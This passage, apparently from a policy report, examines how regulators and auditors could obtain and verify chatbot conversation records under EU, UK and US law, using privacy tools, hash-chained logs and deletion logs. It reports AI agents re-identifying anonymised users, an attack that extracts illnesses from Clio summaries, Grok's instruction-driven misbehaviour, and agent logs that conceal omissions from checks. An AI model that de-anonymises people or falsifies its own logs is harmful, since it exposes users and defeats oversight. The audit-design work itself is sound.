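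An independent auditor must check each year whether the company has met its duties. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI will choose the auditor. OpenAI must, however, give that auditor access to all relevant data. The audit mainly examines the company's controls, but an auditor could hardly judge the steps taken to protect mental well-being without asking whether they work. The first services that the Commission designated published their audits about 15 months after their duties began. On that timetable, OpenAI's first audit would appear in spring 2028.

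The DSA also requires the company to give data access to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

### Whether the designation covers ordinary chat

In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission described ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it can answer prompts by searching the web. But most people who confide in a chatbot are not searching for anything, and lawyers and journalists disagree about whether the new duties cover those conversations.

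Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the narrow view, drawing on reporting by Politico. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. By the same reasoning, it would apply when ChatGPT looked up the number of a local crisis line, but perhaps not when the 17-year-old wrote that she couldn't see the point of going on. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that its published EU user figures include only people who use ChatGPT for search, which fits this reading.

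In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the duties could extend beyond search to chat. They put the number of search users at 159.1 million, only a fraction of ChatGPT's users in the EU, but observe that the designation does not appear to separate its functions. The DSA requires a company to assess its service "and its related systems," and they argue that chat could be a related system. Even if it isn't, they expect the risk assessment to examine how OpenAI designs and uses the underlying model, which also generates the chat replies. Their comparison with Snapchat gives this view less support, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its messaging service, and a conversation with a chatbot looks more like messaging.

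Search and chat are hard to separate in ChatGPT. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically searches the live web for some questions. A single conversation can therefore switch between search and chat. If the 17-year-old exchanged 94 messages with ChatGPT and it searched the web for two of its replies, an auditor who received only those two would learn almost nothing about how it had treated her.

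Several people anticipated this problem. The legal scholar Joan Barata warned, in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argued that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, partly because its conversations persist. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2026) argued instead that a service which synthesizes answers does the job of a search engine and should have the same duties.

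The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead, but Stan thinks this might have helped OpenAI avoid liability. Platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model.

The broader reading fits the purpose of the risk assessment better. Few people become emotionally dependent on search results, so the duty on mental well-being would cover little under a search-only reading. But the announcement does not settle the question, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the narrower reading.

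### A request for data on distress handling

Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to know how many suicidal users ChatGPT's safety system missed in the first half of 2027. She needs risk scores, safety events, configuration records and a random sample of conversations that includes some the system did not flag. None of this is public. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that the DSA's right to public data, in Article 40(12), is meant for material such as public posts, so she has to apply under Article 40(4), the route for vetted researchers.

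The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and requires each company to publish a catalogue of the data researchers may request, including how the data are structured. The catalogue should cover data about the risks the company has identified and its efforts to reduce them. It doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can ask for data it doesn't list. But companies don't have to include how long they keep each kind of record, which is what the psychologist most needs to know before she plans her study.

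The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include individual users' engagement histories, results of tests of new features, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. These are close to linked histories and configuration records. The examples do not include chatbot transcripts, but the regulation allows the list to change.

#### From application to delivery

The psychologist applies through an online portal, either to the Dutch regulator or directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which decides because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. She has to prove that she belongs to a research organization, disclose her funding, declare that she has no relevant commercial interests and promise to publish her results free of charge. She also has to show that she can protect the data and that her study needs all of it. If the same data are available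 elsewhere, she must explain why she isn't using that source. She could answer that the ChatGPT histories users donate contain no risk scores or safety flags.

If the Irish regulator approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" that sets the start and end dates and the conditions of access, and publishes a summary of the request. It would probably require the researcher to study conversations about suicide in a secure environment.

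OpenAI can then ask the regulator to amend the request, but Article 40(5) allows only two grounds: that the company does not have access to the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. Under the regulation, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get access, but not automatic grounds for refusing it. An objection that the designation doesn't cover chat fits neither of the two grounds, so OpenAI would probably have to raise it with the regulator earlier or take it to court.

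If the regulator rejects the amendment, OpenAI can ask for mediation and must pay for it. The regulator can decline to take part, and if the mediation fails, its decision stands. The time limits add up:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Irish regulator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| OpenAI asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days |
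| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

A dispute that used all of this time would last nearly eight months. It could last longer, since the regulator can extend the first deadline in justified cases and either side can go to court.

Along with the data, OpenAI must give the psychologist the documentation she needs to understand them, such as codebooks and changelogs. It can't make her delete the data or limit her use of standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request provides for that. The rules protect the records well once she has them but do little to protect them while she waits.

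### Whether a company can answer that the data no longer exist

The recitals of the Delegated Regulation, which are introductory paragraphs that guide how courts and regulators interpret it, give "the non-existence of the requested data" as a possible justification for an amendment. The regulator must consider whether the company has substantiated its claim and whether the lack of access is permanent or temporary. It does not have to consider whether the company should have kept the data.

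OpenAI could still give the psychologist the many chats that users had not deleted. But it normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, and the regulator's first decision alone can take about 16 weeks. By the time OpenAI received the request, most of the chats that users had deleted out of shame or fear would be gone, and OpenAI could truthfully tell the regulator so. Nothing in Article 40 would clearly prevent OpenAI from deleting its classifiers' scores after a week.

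But Article 40(6) requires a company that asks for an amendment to propose another way of providing the data, or other data good enough for the study. OpenAI might offer weekly totals, or conversations from a later month. The totals would help the psychologist only if OpenAI had also measured how often its classifier was wrong, and the later conversations might be with a different model.

The DSA's one retention duty requires companies to keep the documents that support their risk assessments for at least three years. If OpenAI used an estimate of missed suicidal conversations to assess the risk to mental well-being, it would have to keep the documents behind that estimate. These might include the classifier's instructions and error rates, and perhaps the labels assigned by the people who checked it. The term "supporting documents" probably does not cover every conversation the company counted.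 The duty also gives a company little reason to measure more than it must, since it has to keep only what it used.

According to the Delegated Regulation, Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation under the GDPR for any processing needed to provide the data named in a reasoned request. OpenAI could therefore hardly cite European privacy law as a reason to delete those data after receiving a request. But it can't use that obligation to justify storing everyone's conversations before a request arrives, in case a researcher might want them.

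The psychologist's best chance may be to request data from future conversations. If she applied in January 2027 for data from July to December, OpenAI could receive the request before July and would have time to arrange to keep a sample. The regulation doesn't appear to rule this out, since the regulator sets the dates of access. But such a study can't investigate something that has already gone wrong. OpenAI would also know which months she was studying and could be unusually careful during them.

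Unlike researchers, the Commission can order a very large service to keep documents that the Commission needs to check compliance. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, after Grok had produced sexualized images of real people. A similar order could stop OpenAI from deleting safety logs, but the Commission would have to know in advance which logs mattered. EU lawmakers could solve much of this problem by letting the national regulator order a company to keep a sample of the requested records as soon as the regulator receives a serious application from researchers.

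### What has happened to requests so far

Researchers' right of access to non-public data was supposed to begin on February 17, 2024. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, applied that day for data about the use of chatbots before the European Parliament elections, according to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*. But the detailed rules came into force 20 months later, long after the elections. That wait was longer than the 18 months for which Google keeps activity in its Gemini apps by default.

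AlgorithmWatch tried again in the autumn of 2025, in the first week of the new rules. This time it asked about AI Overviews, the automatic summaries that Google places above its search results. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the summary and stay on Google. The request went to the German regulator for a first assessment. Google may well have made these measurements for its own purposes, so it might be able to provide them even if it has deleted individual search histories.

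Another early application failed. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that researchers submitted through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected it on February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the researchers had not proved that they were independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. Inexperience does little to explain the rejection, since two of the researchers had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

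On May 19, 2026, the European Commission and a group of national regulators met the largest platforms and search engines to help launch the first data requests from vetted researchers (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In a keynote that September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that no application had yet succeeded and described the companies' data catalogues as underdeveloped and highly superficial (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

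Vermeulen and Lemoine had written earlier that month that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its vetted access to study Google. The two accounts conflict, and AlgorithmWatch's article describes only an application. In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the law firm Matheson likewise expected the Irish regulator to issue its first reasoned request soon, but reported none.

If no regulator had issued a reasoned request by September, no company could yet have answered one by claiming that the data were gone. The applications known to have failed did so at the vetting stage. There is therefore no decided case to show how regulators will treat deletion, only the wording of the law.

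Access to public data has a longer record, which varies greatly by company. X has rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters, according to Bruns. The Commission found that X had broken the law through restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews and tight quotas (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*). X had also turned away researchers from outside the EU, citing data protection, although Article 40(12) does not exclude them (Tech Policy Press, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). Under Article 40(4), a regulator decides who gets access, which should prevent some of this obstruction. But X delayed requests even for posts that anyone can read, so companies will probably resist requests for private conversations much harder.

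### The AI Act's logging duties

A right of access would be more useful if another law made companies create and keep the records. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly to help identify dangerous situations. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

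The AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from the rest of the debate. A company that offers a companion app under its own name is normally the provider, even if another company trained the model. A deployer is an organization or professional that uses the system in its work, such as a clinic. The provider's duty in Article 19 would therefore be the relevant one for most consumer chatbots.

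But most companion chatbots aren't high-risk, because the classification depends on what a system is for. The Act's list includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and border control, and a separate category covers safety-critical products such as some medical devices. Companionship is not on the list, even if a chatbot harms its user. An app sold as a treatment for depression might qualify as a medical device. A companion app that infers a user's feelings from the sound of her voice might count as an emotion recognition system and therefore have to keep logs. That duty wouldn't extend to inferring her feelings from typed messages, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data.

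Companies don't yet have to keep even these logs. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Once the duties apply, keeping logs for six months will cover the Irish regulator's 80-working-day review, but not a dispute that goes through mediation. Article 12 also requires companies to record events, not the full text of conversations, so a log that showed only a risk flag and a helpline notice might well comply.

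The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, which can include deaths. This could preserve some evidence about incidents the developer knows about, but it would not help identify harmed users whom nobody had noticed.

### Britain and the United States

Britain has a weaker right of access but a clearer duty to preserve some records. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, safety researchers have a right to information from online services only if ministers write regulations that require the services to share it. The right would also cover only services under the Online Safety Act. As passed in 2023, that Act reached chatbots mainly when they searched the web or let users share content with one another. The British rules therefore raised much the same question about private chat as the EU's designation of ChatGPT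 did.

The 2025 Act also lets Ofcom, the British regulator, order a service to retain information about a dead child's use of it so that a coroner can investigate. If a chatbot falls under the Online Safety Act, such an order could preserve the child's whole chat history, including the ordinary conversations that California's law lets companies delete. But Ofcom can issue the order only after the child has died, so it would not preserve anything already deleted.

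The United States has no federal law that gives researchers a comparable right. A group of senators first proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would have the National Science Foundation review research projects and require large platforms to supply the data. Its sponsors wrote it for social media, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that talks privately with one person at a time.

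## How auditors can examine conversations while protecting users and checking completeness

An auditor who gets access to chatbot conversations could expose the people who wrote them. The auditor also has to trust that the company has handed over everything it was supposed to. Decent methods exist for both problems, but some of the best ways to protect users also make it easier for a company to leave things out.

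### Why removing names is not enough

The easiest protection is to remove names, addresses and other identifying details before the auditor reads anything. If the software replaces a friend's name with the same placeholder throughout a user's history, the auditor can still see that the user stopped mentioning "Person 1" in March. Removing these details protects the user from a casual reader, but not from someone trying to identify her.

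A long history gives such a person many clues to a user's identity. Suppose the 17-year-old never gives her name, but mentions over several months that she plays the oboe, that the paper mill in her town has closed and that her brother is at a naval academy. She may be the only person who fits all three clues, even though thousands of people fit each one.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether AI agents can combine clues like these. From logs that AOL released in 2006, they chose 40 search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, leaving out any in which people had searched for their own names. An agent with web access identified 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In a separate test, they traced one of 30 redacted ChatGPT conversations to a named person.

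For *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. The best AI agents identified the person behind almost half of the interviews. Wen and Li then took a sample of the interviews that agents could identify and masked the remaining names of places and organizations. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample.

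Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names and found matches for 43, or 3.4%. The rate for ordinary chatbot users may be lower, because the interviewees were unusually easy to find online and most people's family quarrels aren't on the web. But a classmate or an ex-husband would recognize details that no search engine could match to a person.

Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the agents' average accuracy. This method would be a poor choice for an auditor, who might misjudge a chatbot's advice to a girl about her mother if the software had changed "mother" to "aunt".

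Users can be recognizable from their writing style and topics even when their names never appear. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, matched anonymous chats to earlier chats by known users. They correctly linked at least one chat for about 10% of users in the public WildChat collection and for 50% to 75% of users in a smaller set of coding chats. With the same settings, they also wrongly matched up to 10% of the users who had no earlier chats to find. Tools that rewrote the text to disguise its author barely helped. Anyone who held a user's older chats under her name might therefore be able to identify her chats in an anonymous archive.

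### Rooms where nobody can copy the text

If nobody can reliably anonymize the text, it is safer to control who reads it and where. In a secure viewing room, the auditor works on a computer that blocks copying, printing and internet access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare such arrangements to the "clean rooms" that companies use to share secrets before a merger. They propose backing these arrangements with confidentiality agreements, liability for leaks and professional penalties.

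Blocking the internet removes the agents' best tool, but some of the models that Wen and Li tested without web search still identified 15% to 28% of the interviews from what they had learned in training. An auditor who uses an AI model inside the room should therefore limit it to little more than labeling conversations.

Auditors can still remember what they read in a secure room, and working there is slower. At two minutes each, the 38,000 conversations in the earlier sampling example would take one person almost 1,300 hours. The company may also be able to see which conversations the auditor opens, especially where it can insist on review at its own premises, as it can in California. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the auditor's tests.

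### Sending questions instead of copying conversations

The Center for Humane Technology suggests learning from Sentinel, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses to monitor the safety of medicines. In Sentinel, hospitals and insurers keep their own health records, and researchers query the system and receive only the answers.

With a similar system for chatbots, auditors could ask every company how many users aged 13 to 17 scored above 0.5 on a classifier for suicidal thoughts in March and saw no crisis line. The conversations would stay with the companies, so there would be no central archive to steal. But the answers would have the same weaknesses as any other automatic count, and they would be hard to compare across companies unless every company used the same classifier.

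Anthropic tried something close to this in spring 2026. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, and Anthropic ran them through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May, excluding those from business and API customers. Anthropic reviewed every group of results by hand before sharing it.

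This was an advance for research, but it would be a weak audit. A company that reviews findings for private details could also remove an embarrassing one, and the outside researchers would have no way of knowing. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. The study also could not have covered companion apps that other companies build on Claude.

Summaries can also leak private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real ones. An outsider who knew a little about a patient and added specially written chats to the data could learn the patient's illness from the summaries in up to 65% of cases. Clio's automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

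The attack became less successful as the number of chats grew, and Anthropic reported that testers in the spring pilot had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that those testers did not consider an attacker who could both plant conversations and read the published results. One of the three researchers works at Google, which has developed a rival approach, but their criticism seems fair.

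Exact counts can also expose individual users, even if the company leaves small numbers blank. Suppose a query finds 40 users in a school district who show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the same query excluding 17-year-old girls finds 39. If only one 17-year-old girl in the district uses the app, anyone who knows who she is can infer that she showed those signs.

### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to the answers. A method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by no more than a fixed factor:

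probability with her data ≤ e^ε × probability without her data

The same limit applies in reverse. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

If ε is set to 0.5, the usual method adds noise to the count of 40 users from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose scale is 1/0.5, or 2. The published count will then fall between 34 and 46 about 95% of the time. Any published count is at most 1.65 times as likely with the girl's data as without it. A classmate who thought there was a 50% chance that she was among the cases could raise that estimate to 62% at most.

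If ε were 0.1, the same classmate would learn almost nothing, but the published count could easily be anywhere from 10 to 70. The noise doesn't grow with the count, so an error of six hardly matters among 4,000 cases but is a serious problem when an auditor divides 40 cases among ten age groups.

Each new answer also weakens the protection. Ten queries at ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of 5, which raises the factor from 1.65 to 148. Somebody therefore has to limit how many questions auditors can ask about the same people.

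Researchers have begun to apply differential privacy to chatbot logs. *Urania* (2025), from Google, describes a system that, much like Clio, groups conversations and summarizes each group. It bases the summaries on common keywords, and its privacy guarantee holds even if the language model makes mistakes. In tests, evaluators preferred its summaries to ones made without the privacy protection. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of how people use AI to make and edit images, explains that Urania can also answer multiple-choice questions about each conversation and add up the answers.

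Urania protects each conversation separately, so its guarantee is weaker for someone who depends on a chatbot and uses it often. If a user has 250 conversations in the data, the worst-case privacy loss (ε) for their whole history is 250 times the ε for one conversation. A study of dependence should protect each user's whole history, which requires more noise. Urania is also likely to drop keywords that only a few people use, so it can miss rare harms, as Clio can.

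*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), also from Google, describes a more private system, which runs a language model on transcripts inside sealed hardware and releases only differentially private totals. This protects users very well, but no clinician could read the transcripts to check the model's labels.

Noise can also hide missing records. If a company dropped five of the 40 cases before running the query, a published figure of 38 would look normal. A sensible compromise is to give the auditor exact counts in the secure room and add noise only to the published figures.

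### How an audit can end up with the wrong records

A company can mislead an auditor without falsifying records by filtering the sample. OpenAI proposed such a filter in the copyright case, offering only the chats that matched its search terms instead of all 20 million. A filter for the word "suicide" would miss the chats of the 17-year-old, who never used it.

The dates a sample covers also affect what auditors find. According to Bloomberg Law, the judge in that case ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million extra logs from before the company began blocking copies of protected books and articles. Later logs would presumably have contained less copying. Similarly, a sample that started a week after a safety update would make a chatbot look safer than it had been over the whole year.

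A changed threshold is harder to spot. If the company raised its risk threshold in April, the full set of flagged conversations would mislead an auditor in the same way that referral counts would mislead a reader. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift" and warn that a company may change a filter for only some users or at certain times of day. An auditor should therefore check that the settings under review are the ones people use.

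#### Facebook's missing users

Facebook gave academics a large dataset on the links its users saw, clicked and shared, through the Social Science One research partnership. In September 2021 it admitted that the American data left out everyone with no detectable political leanings, about half of its US users. Researchers had used the flawed version since February 2020, and dozens of papers relied on it, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

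Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, caught the mistake when he noticed that the data did not match a report that Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content (Tech Newsday, *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data*, 2021). If Facebook had not published that report, the error might have lasted much longer.

The error made Facebook look worse. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) estimated that fake news accounted for 10% of clicks in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data. Facebook therefore had little reason to make the error on purpose, but papers based on the data could still be wrong.

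Facebook's disclosed rule for selecting links distorted the results more. The dataset included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and people share fake news more readily than most other links. In a more representative sample, fake news accounted for only 2.5% of clicks. Because Allen and colleagues knew the rule, they could apply it to other data and measure its effect. Nobody could correct for the missing half of users until someone discovered the omission.

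After Facebook gave misinformation researchers flawed data, the researcher Cody Buntain told the New York Times that his colleagues "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data" (*Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*). Researchers who use chatbot companies' data face much the same problem. The Center for Humane Technology complains that they have to trust that the data are "accurate and whole."

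#### The Soelberg chats

In the Soelberg case, the family knows that records are missing but can't tell what is in them. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that the chatbot affirmed his belief that she was monitoring him and had tried to poison him.

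Fortune (2025) reported that the publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of the user killing himself or his mother. According to Dataconomy, the estate alleged that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full history, citing a separate confidentiality agreement.

The missing chats could strengthen the estate's case or OpenAI's defense. Privacy is more complicated here than in the Raine case because the user was Adams's son, so a right to download one's own logs would not have given her estate access to his chats. A court can settle the matter by having a judge or a neutral expert read the chats in private, but even a neutral expert would need some way to confirm that the file was complete.

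### How to check that nothing is missing

The auditor should choose the sample. The company would give the auditor a list of codes for every conversation in the period, with dates but no text. The auditor would pick codes at random only after receiving the list, so the company could not choose or swap in better conversations. This doesn't help if the worst conversations were never on the list.

#### Chained hashes

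Chained hashes make it hard to change a record without anyone noticing. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. In a chain, each record's code also depends on the previous record's code.

The example below replaces a real hash with a toy rule that multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the new record and keeps the last two digits. The 17-year-old's message scored 62 out of 100, above the threshold of 50, but the chatbot showed no crisis line. Months later, somebody changed the threshold in the log to 70 so that the chatbot would appear to have followed company policy.

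| Record | Original number | Original code | Edited number | New code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk score | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Threshold | 50 | 84 | 70 | 04 |
| Crisis lines shown | 0 | 88 | 0 | 28 |

The second code was originally 84, the last two digits of 62 × 7 + 50 = 484. The edit changes it to 04, which also changes the third code from 88 to 28, even though nobody touched the third record. An auditor who had written down 88 before the edit would know that something had changed. Real hashes are so long that nobody can realistically find a false record that produces the same code.

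But the auditor must receive the final code before the company makes the edit. Otherwise, the company could recalculate the chain and present 28 as the original. It could also drop the third record, because the first two form a valid chain ending in 84. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for AI systems that design DNA, therefore recommends that another party hold both the latest code and the number of entries. A chatbot company could send these two numbers to a regulator every night without revealing what anyone wrote.

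The company can also delete a transcript's text without invalidating the hash chain, as long as the chain contains only the transcript's hash.

Hashing can't prove that the company logged every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hashed log for AI agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal." Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give an invented example in which an AI agent's log passes every check but contains only three emails, while the company's mail server shows four. They also cite an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, whereas a log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28.

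#### Deletion logs and outside totals

A deletion log records when and why the company deleted each conversation, but not its contents. Suppose the nightly counts show that users had 1,000,000 conversations in March. If 930,000 remain and the deletion log lists 68,000 more, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 2,000.

Such a log could have settled much of the dispute over whether OpenAI deleted ChatGPT logs it should have kept, as news publishers allege and OpenAI denies. It would not have helped with the publishers' other claim, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, that OpenAI hid for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their articles.

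To check whether a company failed to log any conversations, an auditor needs a count from an outside source. When a companion app pays to use another company's model, that company's billing records can provide one. If the app's logs show 9.2 million requests in March but the model's developer billed for 9.5 million, the 300,000 difference needs an explanation. Some of those requests may be failed attempts or staff tests. A company that runs its own model won't have these billing records, but the auditor could compare its logs with traffic totals from an outside network provider, if the company uses one.

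Comparing totals will reveal large gaps like Facebook's but not small ones. The 150 suicidal conversations that the classifier missed in the earlier example would be 0.015% of a million, too few to stand out among failed requests. The auditor could also plant conversations and check whether they appear on the company's list. If the company had lost 3% of its conversations at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 100 planted conversations was missing. Some of the planted conversations should involve a crisis, since a dishonest company would most want to hide those.

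Zhao and colleagues point out that it is much easier to disprove a claim than to confirm it. Suppose a company claims that every user who scored above 0.5 in March saw a crisis line. One reliable record of a user who didn't would refute the claim. To confirm it, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover everyone who scored above 0.5. If a needed log is missing, Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor call the claim "undecidable" and name the log. That is better than treating the missing log as proof of safety or harm.

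### How much access auditors should get

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
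| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system, record or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

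They recommend level 1 as a minimum for companies with the most advanced models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 at the earliest, and level 4 later that year.

Level 1 would be of little use in auditing distress handling, because the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. An auditor at level 2 could have caught a mistake like Facebook's by comparing the sample with other totals. But level 2 still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and that assumption is hard to justify for a company facing wrongful-death suits.

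The levels also suit audits of harm to users poorly. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine. But much of the deeper access they describe is to training data and models' inner workings, which would not show whether a teenager in crisis saw a helpline. An auditor would learn more about that from a random sample of conversations and a reliable record of the thresholds. The proposal also covers only companies with advanced models, so it leaves out many small companion apps, few of which could afford even a level 1 audit.

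Two of the proposals would be useful in any harm audit. First, an audit's conclusions should lapse when the company makes a material change, which could include a new safety classifier or a different threshold. Second, auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, and an independent body should settle disputes. Privacy will sometimes be a good reason not to give an auditor a copy of a conversation. It is a much weaker reason for refusing to let the auditor read it in a secure room, and weaker still for refusing to disclose how many conversations there were.

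## The minimum records for a credible harm audit

A secure reading room is of little use if the company has already deleted the records auditors need. How much a company must keep depends on what the audit needs to find out. Five questions cover most of what matters about users' distress and dependence.

| Audit question | Records needed | How long they must last | What nobody could know without them |
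|---|---|---|---|
| How often did the safety system miss a crisis? | Risk scores for every conversation, flagged transcripts, a random sample of unflagged transcripts | 30 months | How many people in crisis the classifier failed to flag |
| Was the response adequate? | Flagged transcripts, safety events, whether the user followed a referral | Three years for transcripts, 30 months for the rest | Whether the helpline number came with good advice or bad |
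| Did dependence rise after a product change? | Linked histories and surveys from a panel of users, the configuration record | From some months before the change to a year after it | Whether the same people became more dependent or different people arrived |
| Did minors fare worse? | Everything in the first two rows, with age brackets and a separate sample for minors | As in the first two rows | Whether a good average hides failures among teenagers |
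| Did the safeguards work as claimed? | The configuration record, safety events, complaints, a deletion log | The product's life plus five years for the configuration record, three years for complaints, 30 months for the rest | Whether a missing referral was a malfunction or company policy |

Thirty months covers a two-year audit cycle, like California's, plus six months for the auditor to finish. The three years for transcripts and the five years after a product's withdrawal are periods that Adam's Law already uses.

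### One row of data per conversation

Most of the minimum records contain no conversation text. The company would keep one row of data for each conversation. For the 17-year-old who wrote at 1:40 a.m., the row might show a user code, a start at 11:50 p.m., 94 messages, an age of 16 or 17, memory off, configuration 212, a highest risk score of 0.62 and no crisis line shown. Entry 212 in the configuration record would list the model, its instructions, the classifier version and a risk threshold of 0.7. From these two records, an auditor could see that the company had set its threshold above her score.

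The user code is the most sensitive part of the row because it links separate scores into a history of one person's distress. Auditors of distress handling need only a short stretch of that history, so the company could give most users a new code every 90 days and keep permanent codes for people who have joined a research panel. A code change would occasionally split the record of a single crisis, but the audit would lose little as a result.

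The age brackets should divide at 16 as well as 18, because Adam's Law, in the text published by GovBuddy, has looser rules on chatbot memory for 16- and 17-year-olds than for younger children. The row should also show how the company determined the user's age. If many 15-year-olds pass as adults, their bad experiences will be counted in the adult figures, and the service will look safer for minors than it is. The row should also show how the memory setting was chosen, since the law lets only a parent change a child's default.

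The configuration record has to cover more than the model's name, because a chatbot's instructions also affect what it says. In May 2025, a change to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes what companies should keep for investigators. A log of model versions alone could not have explained this behavior. Companies often have the information they need, but *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Companies also release updates to some users before others, so each row of the records needs its own configuration number because a dated list of changes can't show which version a user had.

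The company should store every score, including the low ones, so that an auditor can find the conversations just below the threshold and check them for missed crises. For safety events, it should log when it showed a crisis line and whether the user tapped it. Oduro wants companies to report the time to handoff, as do Vecchione and colleagues, and an auditor could estimate it from the times of the first high score and the referral. A tap doesn't prove that the user got help, and a user who didn't tap may have called from another phone. Crisis lines should not tell chatbot companies whether a user called or got help, because callers expect confidentiality.

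A company could still leave conversations out of the log. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes requiring every action by an AI agent to pass through a checkpoint that records it first. A chatbot's server could log each reply before sending it, so that if logging failed by accident, the reply would not go out. A dishonest company could build a way around the checkpoint, so the auditor would still need totals from an outside source to check the log against.

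### Which conversations to keep as text

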